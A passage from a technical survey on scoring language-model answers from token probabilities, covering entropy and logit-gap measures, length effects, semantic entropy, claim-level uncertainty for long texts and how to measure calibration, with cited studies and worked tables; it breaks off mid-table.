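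Zhu and colleagues also restarted the model several times from the last valid step. In more than 20% of the failed attempts, at least one restart reached the right answer, so the model could solve those problems but had made an error along the way. This test is generous because each extra restart adds another chance of success. The entropy spike is also averaged over known errors, so it does not show how many similar spikes occur in sound reasoning.

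### Tokens that change the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether a different token would have led to a different answer. They used GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each, and recorded one response to each question. At every position in the response, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the resulting text 30 times. They then looked for points at which the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

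The share of responses with at least one such point ranged from 0%, on a puzzle about tracking coin flips, to 63%, on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. It was 27% for school mathematics problems and 43% for multiple-choice questions on many subjects. These shares are rough because each task had only 30 questions, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but the examples show the kind of point a deferral trigger has to detect.

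One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer. Once the model had written "Mia", almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Confidence in the final answer rose from about 40% at the first token to almost 100% at the last. A trigger based only on the final answer would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

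The answer to a physics question also depended on a single digit. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and wrote 9.8 m/s² when the correct answer was 8.9. The top-two ratio was 1.9, so a threshold of 2 would have caught the error. Some forks came at tokens that look trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an open parenthesis or the word "by".

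The probabilities alone do not distinguish a harmless choice between "Okay" and "Alright" from a parenthesis that changes the result. To tell them apart, one can continue the text from each alternative and compare the answers. Bigelow and colleagues' full analysis took about a million tokens per response, far too many for routine use. A deployed system could apply the test only at a flagged position, where five continuations from each of the top two tokens would require ten short runs.

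### Which measures separate right answers from wrong ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well four measures predict correctness: entropy, top-20 confidence, the top token's logprob, and the logit gap, which is the difference between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely tokens. They averaged each measure over the whole response.

They made two comparisons. The first was an AUROC measuring how well certainty separated right from wrong responses to the same question. The second took pairs of questions that the model answered with different success rates and recorded how often the easier question had the higher average certainty. The table also includes the ordinary AUROC, which pools the responses to all questions. Chance is 0.5 in every column.

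| Measure | Responses to the same question | Easier and harder questions | All responses pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.799 |
| Top-20 confidence | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.797 |
| Entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.707 |
| Top token's logprob | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.697 |

A deferral system normally has one answer to each of many questions, so the pooled figures are closest to its task. Those figures look fairly good mainly because the measures separate hard questions from easy ones. About 99% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compare responses to different questions. The measures are much less useful for picking the best of several answers to one question, where entropy and the top token's logprob were barely better than chance.

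The logit gap and top-20 confidence probably did better because they distinguish between positions where the model is almost certain of the next token. Suppose the runner-up token has a probability of one in a thousand at one position and one in a million at another. The entropy is below 0.01 at both, but the log of the ratio between the top two probabilities is 6.9 at the first and 13.8 at the second. Most positions in a response are this close to certain, so capturing these differences can improve an average over the response.

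The advantage depended on the model. For Gemma 4 26B, the pooled AUROC was 0.763 with the logit gap and 0.588 with entropy, while for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B it was about 0.83 with either. For GPT-OSS-20B, no measure exceeded 0.69. In a separate set of responses, measuring the gap to the third token instead of the twentieth lowered the average for easier and harder questions only from 0.761 to 0.738, so an API that returns five candidates supplies most of the information.

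### Doubt about wording, doubt about fact, and chance

All five measures have the same values at position A whether or not both of its leading candidates are acceptable. The candidates might be "big" and "large", where either will do, or "Paris" and "Lyon" in reply to a request to name a French city, where both are right. But they might also be "1912" and "1915" as the year a bridge opened. At least one of those is wrong, so deferral may be sensible.

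A system can remove some doubt about wording by adding the probabilities of candidates that mean the same thing. Treating "big" and "large" as one candidate raises the top probability to 0.94 and lowers the entropy from 0.88 to 0.23. The two years stay separate, so the doubt about the bridge remains. Little doubt about wording arises when the model must choose from a fixed list of labels with distinct meanings.

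Adding up the probabilities of synonyms does not help when a question has several right answers or calls for a random one. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten requests for a random outcome or a free choice, such as flipping a coin or picking a Shakespeare play. They ran each request five times unchanged and five times with an added instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". All the answers were valid, but their probabilities were far from those of a random draw. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 with the added instruction.

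| Request | Average probability of GPT-4.1's answer | Probability in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Roll a die | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.20 | 0.026 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 0.04 | 0.013 |

A trigger that deferred whenever the probability fell below 0.5 would release the answers for the coin toss and the die roll but withhold those for the play and the bingo ball. All four answers are equally acceptable, so the trigger would be responding to differences unrelated to correctness. The coin result also supports Wagner and Abend's warning about treating token probabilities as the odds of events, since both models chose heads every time with a probability close to 1.

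DeepSeek's results also raise doubt about whether the reported probabilities match the distribution that produced the answers. The model rolled a 4 in all ten runs, although the average reported probability of that answer was 0.3 in the first five runs and 0.59 in the other five. If the API had picked tokens with those probabilities, the chance of ten 4s in a row would have been at most about 1 in 5,600.

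Whether a question has more than one right answer cannot be calculated from the probabilities, so the system has to determine this from the request. A developer can exempt open-ended requests from the deferral trigger, or judge the answers by whether they meet the stated conditions. If the user needs a random outcome, the system should call a random-number generator instead of relying on the model's choice.

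## Scoring a whole answer from its tokens

A deferral trigger usually needs one confidence score for an answer of several tokens. Each method of combining the token probabilities into that score can hide a different kind of uncertainty.

### Combining the positions

We can compare two answers. The first has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.35, 0.99 and 0.97. The second has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. In the table, pₜ is the probability of the token at position t, and T is the number of tokens.

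| Rule | Calculation | Five-token answer | Twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Πₜ pₜ | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | (Πₜ pₜ)^(1/T) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | Lowest pₜ | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Median | Middle pₜ | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Sliding window | Lowest geometric mean of any three tokens in a row | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of that exact text. It gives the two answers nearly the same score, even though one has a single very doubtful token and the other has slight doubt throughout. It also shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 defers every answer of 14 tokens or more.

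The geometric mean, which many papers call length-normalised likelihood, removes this penalty but dilutes the effect of a single weak token. If the 0.35 token sat among 49 others at 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.97, higher than the score of the twenty-token answer, which has no weak token. If the weak token were the year in a historical answer, the high score would hide uncertainty about the key fact.

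The minimum token probability reflects the weakest token in an answer of any length, but no other token affects it. If the lowest probability is 0.35, an answer with ten such tokens scores the same as an answer with one. Harmless uncertainty about wording also lowers the score, and a long answer is more likely to contain a low value.

The minimum and the median are both quantiles, values below which a given share of the token probabilities fall. The median ranks the five-token answer above the other because only one of its five tokens has a low probability. A sliding window detects short runs of low-probability tokens, but the developer has to choose its width. A learned combination weights several of these numbers, using weights fitted to labelled answers.

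### How length distorts the score

*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules in a cascade, where a small model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. The experiments used FLAN-T5 models, which are now several generations old. On French-to-English translation, the product of the token probabilities tended to pass on long outputs, while the geometric mean tended to pass on short ones. Some long outputs did need to be passed on, because the small model often repeated itself, but the product passed on too many.

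The table shows how much each rule improved the cascade's average quality compared with passing on cases at random. The average covers every possible share of cases passed on.

| Task | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | 80% quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
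| French-to-English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |

The product and the minimum did worse than chance on trivia questions but did best on the Swahili questions. No single quantile worked everywhere, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on a set of quantiles plus the product and the geometric mean. For tasks with a right answer, they labelled a training case as worth deferring only if the larger model was right and the small model was wrong. A question that both models get wrong therefore counts as not worth deferring, however unsure the small model is, and the network's score estimates whether deferral will help.

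Normalising for length can also discard useful information. *TokUR* (2025) reports that, on three sets of mathematics problems, dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC for detecting wrong solutions, and a score based on length alone was competitive. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that normalisation can replace one length bias with another. Developers should therefore test answer length alone as a baseline. If length predicts errors as well as the product of the token probabilities does, the probabilities may be adding little.

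### The first token of the answer

For short factual answers, one position may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, score only the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely candidates at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute:

φ = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. It is not a probability of being right: an even choice between two candidates gives 0.85.

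Gabriel and Wang tested the score on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They mainly compared it with agreement in meaning, drawing ten more answers to each question and measuring how many meant the same as the original. A larger Qwen model judged which answers were correct.

| Score | AUROC on PopQA | AUROC on TriviaQA | Answers generated |
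|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 11 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 11 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.705 | 0.695 | 1 |

The first-token score beat the sampling method, which measures agreement in meaning, by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six model-dataset combinations, so Gabriel and Wang say that their score matches that method. The saving in computation is clearer than the gain in accuracy. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the ten extra answers added little information beyond the first token.

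The result depends on the answer starting with the requested fact. If the model might begin with "In 1912" or "It opened in 1912", the first token reflects a choice of phrasing. A prompt that asks for the bare answer reduces this problem. Developers using an API that lists 20 candidates also have a shorter list than the one Gabriel and Wang tested. Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with the product or the geometric mean, but a broader study from the same year included a similar score.

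### Keeping the local spikes

That study, *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), starts from the dilution problem. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,876 answers into three groups by the average uncertainty of their tokens, then split each group by the size of the spike, meaning how far an answer's most uncertain stretch rose above that average. In the group with the lowest average, 55% of the answers with a large spike were wrong, compared with 22% of the others. The answers with large spikes also had a slightly higher average, but the gap in error rates is large.

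Their method, also called TRACE, records the surprisal and entropy at every position and adds up three terms:

R = 0.40 D + 0.40 M + 0.20 L

D measures entropy, with more weight on early tokens. M is the highest entropy in any window of four tokens. L is the total surprisal divided by T^(1/4), a compromise between the product and the geometric mean. L is 0.75 for the five-token answer above and 0.49 for the twenty-token answer, although their products are nearly equal. The confidence score is e^(−R), and the weights are the same for every task.

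A second version, TRACE+, fits a logistic regression to labelled answers. Its inputs include early and average entropy, the trend in entropy across the answer, and the answer's length. Xu and colleagues compared both versions with 19 other scores on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to multilingual questions (MLQA), arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUROC for both versions and five of the simpler rules.

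| Score | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token's probability | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Minimum | 0.741 | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.585 | 0.717 |
| Geometric mean | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.619 | 0.719 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.753 | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.625 | 0.754 |
| Product | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
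| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

The probability of the first token does about as well as the product on TriviaQA but far worse on MLQA. Gabriel and Wang's score uses the entropy at the first token with content, so this is only a rough test of it, but it suggests that their result may not extend beyond short trivia answers.

TRACE+ learned from labelled answers, while the AUROC figures for the simpler rules came from their raw scores. TRACE needs no labels, so its lead of 0.014 over the product is the fairer measure of what the spikes contribute. Much of TRACE+'s advantage also came from length. Without the length input, its AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.757, about the same as the product's. Removing the inputs that weight entropy by position lowered it only to 0.786. Length does not explain all of this advantage, though, because TRACE+ also had the highest AUROC within each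 of three groups of answers of similar length.

Across seven other models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, TRACE+ averaged 0.817, compared with 0.764 for the best competing score, chosen separately for each model. The AUROC also varied with the type of error: 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names or phrases, and only 0.607 for unsupported factual claims.

The learned version ranks answers on a new task better than it estimates their chance of being right. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the other three tasks and applied it to MLQA, the AUROC held at 0.814, but the Brier score doubled from 0.173 to 0.347. A developer who moves such a score to a new task should refit it on labelled answers from that task before relying on its values.

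### One answer in several wordings

Every rule so far scores one text, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened and gives these probabilities to whole replies: 0.36 to "1912", 0.30 to "In 1912", 0.24 to "It opened in 1912" and 0.10 to "1915". The product of the token probabilities for the most likely reply is 0.36, although the three replies that give 1912 have a total probability of 0.90. A trigger that defers when the product is below 0.5 would defer here because the probability is split among different phrasings.

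Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty over meanings instead. The system draws several answers at random, typically 5 or 10 according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The system then adds up the probability in each group and takes the entropy over the groups:

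H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of probability in group c. In the bridge example, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.30, and the entropy over the two years is 0.33.

Implementations estimate the shares differently. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, weights each sampled answer by its probability when the probability is available. Other versions count the answers in each group. Counting requires no logprobs, so it works with APIs that withhold them or hide the model's reasoning.

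Semantic entropy requires about ten extra generations per question, plus comparisons between the answers. Studies disagree about whether the result justifies the extra computation. Phillips and colleagues found it the strongest single method on TriviaQA and on biomedical questions, though it still failed at strict error targets. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found it roughly level with the plain product of token probabilities across six question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy was ahead for four of their six models, mostly by small margins.

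In *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), semantic entropy did much worse than the product, with an average AUROC of 0.618 against 0.715. Part of the gap may be because Nguyen and colleagues generated the answers with diverse beam search. This method pushes the answers apart, so the spread of their meanings may be a weaker measure of the model's uncertainty. A developer should try the product first and use sampling only if it clearly does better on the task.

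### Comparing whole candidate answers

Other methods replace random samples with a list of the most probable complete answers, which beam search can produce.

*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) proposes two scores. The first divides the probability of the best candidate by that of the k-th. Suppose the top three candidates have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, and the tenth has 0.002. The best candidate's own probability is low, but its ratio to the tenth is 150, which suggests the model clearly prefers a small set of answers. If the other nine candidates all had 0.05, the ratio would be only 6. The second score, tail thinness, rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one and sums their squares. It is high when a few candidates hold most of the probability.

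Flores and colleagues tested both on two small models, BART and Flan-T5, measuring how closely each score tracked the quality of the output. For German–English translation with BART, the rank correlation was 0.65 for the ratio and 0.03 for the average token probability. On news summaries, neither new score did well. The search kept 100 candidates per input, which takes a lot of computation for long outputs. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, tail thinness had the highest AUROC of any score on arithmetic (0.887) but averaged only 0.714 over the four tasks.

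Neither score depends on what the candidates mean. If the probabilities match, three wordings of the same year give the same ratio as three different years, even though at least two of the different years must be wrong. The ratio is therefore better suited to tasks such as translation, where several outputs can be right, than to questions with one correct answer.

Nguyen and colleagues use the candidates' probabilities to estimate entropy. Their score, PRO, applies the reasoning behind the lower limit for a truncated list of tokens to whole answers. The entropy over all answers must be at least:

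PRO = −ln p_K − Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K)

where p_K is the probability of the last of the K answers kept. With K = 1, this is the negative log of the product. Nguyen and colleagues discard answers below a probability cutoff, which they tune on about 100 examples for each model and dataset. On three question sets and five older open-weight models, PRO averaged an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the product. It still counts wordings as separate answers. Keeping the top two replies about the bridge gives 1.14, far above the 0.33 that the two years would justify.

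Fadeeva and colleagues combine beam search with a check on meaning. They found that random sampling wastes much of its budget on short answers, where 30% to 50% of ten samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search returns ten different candidates, and their score weights each by its probability:

U = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y))

where y is the answer given, bᵢ is a candidate, wᵢ is that candidate's share of the total probability and s is its similarity in meaning to y, from 0 to 1. For the reply "1912" in the bridge example, the three wordings of that year contribute nothing, so U is 0.10, the probability of "1915".

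They measured how well each score ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the result rose from 0.505 with random samples to 0.543 with beam search, compared with 0.410 for the product. All six models improved on average, though one gained only 0.001. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, the product did better, at 0.292 against 0.252. The advantage over random sampling disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, which contain fewer repeats. The method requires control over decoding, and generating the candidates takes almost no extra computation only if the system already uses beam search.

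Token probability scores still miss wrong answers that the model considers highly probable. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Melbourne", the right answer, 0.07.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single score for a biography with 25 factual claims cannot show which claims to doubt, and it may not even correlate with the share that are correct. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The correlation between the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the share of correct claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recent methods, including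 several that *U-Space* (2026) reviews, therefore score each claim or track how uncertainty changes through the text.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) presents KTC, a method that scores claims from token probabilities without generating further answers. KTC separates doubt about wording, such as whether to write "an" or "the", from doubt between contradictory candidates, such as "699" and "499" after "$1,".

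To tell the difference with little computation, KTC looks up which tokens most often appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. Candidates with many neighbours in common can usually replace one another, so KTC treats them as contradictory. It then calculates a form of entropy that takes these contradictions into account. The result equals ordinary entropy if every candidate contradicts every other, and falls towards zero if none do. Finally, KTC combines the token scores within each claim. Dentan and colleagues tried the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product, and the product worked best for every method they tested.

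The evaluation of KTC covered 9,359 claims in English, French, German and Spanish, written by 16 models. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), an older method that uses a separate language model to judge whether candidates contradict each other, was slightly better overall, but KTC was better at the strictest thresholds. Up to the point where each method had found 20% of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims flagged by KTC were false, compared with 69% for CCP. KTC added 5.6% to generation time on a CPU, while versions of CCP with comparable accuracy added 46% even on a GPU.

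Most of KTC's performance comes from ordinary entropy. On a summary measure of precision across all thresholds, entropy alone scored 0.452, and the full method scored 0.476 at its best setting. The 78% figure applies only while the system misses at least four in five false claims. KTC is therefore more useful for marking a few doubtful claims than for confirming that the rest are true.

A system can instead generate several extra responses and check whether each claim recurs in them. Bouchard and colleagues generated ten more responses to each prompt and averaged the probability that each one implied the claim. This simple score was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Scores for whole sentences never exceeded 0.716, partly because one sentence can mix true and false claims. Generating more than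 five extra responses brought almost no further gain. With 25 claims and ten responses, the check requires 250 comparisons, as well as a model to split the text into claims.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to the same task. It sorts 25 fresh responses by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and takes the entropy over the three groups. If all 25 responses contradict the claim, they fall into one group and the entropy is zero, so the claim looks certain when it should be the first to be flagged. The average used by Bouchard and colleagues avoids this problem.

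Another approach turns each claim back into a question. *IUQ* (2026) reports that token-probability scores work less well as responses grow longer, and proposes scoring short answers to questions about each claim instead. Bouchard and colleagues tested a related method, which measures whether repeated answers to such a question agree, and found that it performed much worse than checking the claim against whole responses. In their example, the claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A question about her profession has other correct answers, such as "comedian", so disagreement does not show that the claim is false, and asking whether she was an actor puts the claimed answer in the question.

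A developer who needs one number for the whole text can average the claim scores, since the average correlated best with the share of correct claims. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced that correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, but it may still be better where a single false claim would do harm.

The system can also remove the doubtful claims and rewrite the text from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 original claims, the filter removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

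## Checking whether the probabilities match accuracy

Developers can rarely look up whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Developers therefore have to measure calibration themselves, on their own task.

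### How to measure calibration

The check requires at least several hundred cases, each with a confidence score and a right-or-wrong label. The cases should come from the real task, in the same proportions as users send them.

If the model chooses from fixed labels, the developer divides each label's probability by the total for all the labels. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.48, "B" 0.16, "C" 0.10 and "D" 0.06. These add up to 0.80, so the confidence in "A" is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. A low total suggests that the prompt is not getting the model to answer with a label. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts and used the one that gave the labels the highest total for each model.

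For free text, the developer can group answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the confidence, and counted the case as right if that group's answer was right. If the trigger will use another score, such as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the developer needs to check that score separately.

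The developer then draws a reliability diagram by sorting the cases into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated, below it if the system is overconfident, and above it if the system is underconfident. The table gives the diagram's data for an invented system with 1,000 test cases.

| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | 95% margin of error on accuracy |
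|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | ±0.10 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | ±0.07 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 | ±0.06 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 | ±0.03 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.086. The gaps between probability and accuracy in the two lowest bins could be due to chance, but those above 0.7 are too large for that. A developer who released every answer scoring above 0.9 would expect 3% of them to be wrong, but 12% would be wrong.

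The ECE also needs an error estimate. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, recomputes the ECE, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval, as in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026). When comparing two systems or prompts, each draw should use the same cases for both, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

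Small samples also push the ECE upward, because it adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so chance errors don't cancel. In a perfectly calibrated bin at 70%, the measured accuracy is off by about 11 points on average with 10 cases and about 4 points with 100. To see how much of an ECE comes from this effect, the developer can recompute it with random labels, marking each answer "right" with a probability equal to its score. Only an ECE clearly above the values from random labels is evidence of miscalibration.

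Finally, the developer should repeat the check for each topic, language or type of user with enough cases, because overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another. Suppose a system gives a confidence of 0.80 to 500 billing questions and 500 legal questions. It gets 95% of the billing questions right and 65% of the legal ones. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0, although the error rate on legal questions is 35% rather than the 20% implied by the confidence.

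### What can distort the result

Some papers compute the ECE from the top choice only, and others from every answer option. Suppose a model gives 0.91 to its top choice on every four-option question and 0.03 to each of the others. The top choice is right 70% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The top-choice ECE is 0.21, the gap between probability and accuracy. Over all options, a quarter of the probabilities have a gap of 0.21 and three quarters have a gap of 0.07, so the ECE is 0.105. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use the top choice, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use all four options. The top-choice ECE is the relevant one for deferral because the system gives users only its top answer.

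The number of bins matters most when scores cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Most of the scores were round numbers such as 95 and 100, and the ECE changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. One rule tested in *Calibration without Ground Truth* sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Developers should use the same rule for every system they compare.

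The prompt can have a much larger effect than the bins. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and too high in all 20 with the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the average AUROC rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt. Developers should therefore measure the probabilities with the prompt that the deployed system will use, and check them again after editing that prompt.

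Labelling errors look like model errors. Suppose a model is right on 98% of its most confident answers, but the grading software rejects 5% of those correct answers because their wording differs from the reference answers. The measured accuracy is then about 93%, and a calibrated model appears overconfident. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient matching rule with exact matching, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average.

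Labelling errors can also favour some scores over others. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examined ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to mark shorter responses as right. When overlap measures like this supplied the labels, response length looked competitive as an uncertainty score. Length ranked last when the labels came from a language model, whose judgements of correctness agreed better with human labels. Before trusting automatic labels, a developer can check a sample by hand, including some for long answers.

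### Multiple choice and free text

Much of the early evidence that language models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions. But *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a leading model at the time, was poorly calibrated on question answering. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on many sets of multiple-choice questions, with the models answering by giving the letter of an option listed in the prompt. The largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

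Some later models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from GPT-3.5 were right only 55% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE over all options of 0.04 to 0.10 on MMLU for six more recent base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

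These results depend on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Calibration was also poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of just its letter, which is a single token.

The same study also asked the model whether a proposed answer was true and measured the probability of the "True" label. This worked well when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests. It worked less well when the model had written the answers itself, and without examples in the prompt the probability usually stayed near 50%. A good result on multiple choice is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for a system that answers in free text.

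### Why next-token training tends to calibrate

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Cross-entropy penalises any regular gap between confidence and frequency. To see this in a simple case, suppose we count each answer only as right or wrong. With confidence q and accuracy a, the average loss is:

L(q) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

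The loss is lowest when q equals a. If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, even though the model has learned nothing new about any particular question.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its probabilities with others can lower its loss. For example, if predictions of 0.7 come true 60% of the time, changing them to 0.6 lowers the loss. If they come true 70% of the time, no replacement lowers it. A calibrated predictor can still be far from the best possible one, since other improvements might need information that its probabilities don't contain.

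Minimising cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration, because the model may be unable to make the correction its probabilities need. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. In their example, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No S-shaped curve can match both jumps, and the best-fitting one is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

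A large neural network can represent many corrections to its probabilities with a few extra layers, so training should already have found the easy ones. However, calibration on new cases depends on the loss on new cases. Older image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fit them almost perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on other images. Language models train on so much text that their losses on training text and new text are nearly the same, which may be why they are better calibrated.

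### From tokens to meanings

This argument covers single predictions, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to the meaning of a whole answer. They start with a function B that assigns each possible text z to a group of answers with the same meaning. For a question x, the probability of group k is the total probability of its texts:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all texts z with B(z) = k

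The confidence is the probability of the largest group. In the earlier bridge example, the three wordings of "1912" together give a confidence of 0.90. The model is calibrated over meanings if the largest group is right for 90% of all questions with a confidence of 0.90.

They then define the corrections that could reduce the loss. Each correction multiplies the probability of every text in the largest group by the same factor, which depends only on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. For example, multiplying by 0.64 and rescaling lowers a confidence of 0.70 to 0.60. A model has what the paper calls local loss optimality if none of these corrections lowers its loss. The argument that pretraining leads to calibration has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

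| Step | Support |
|---|---|
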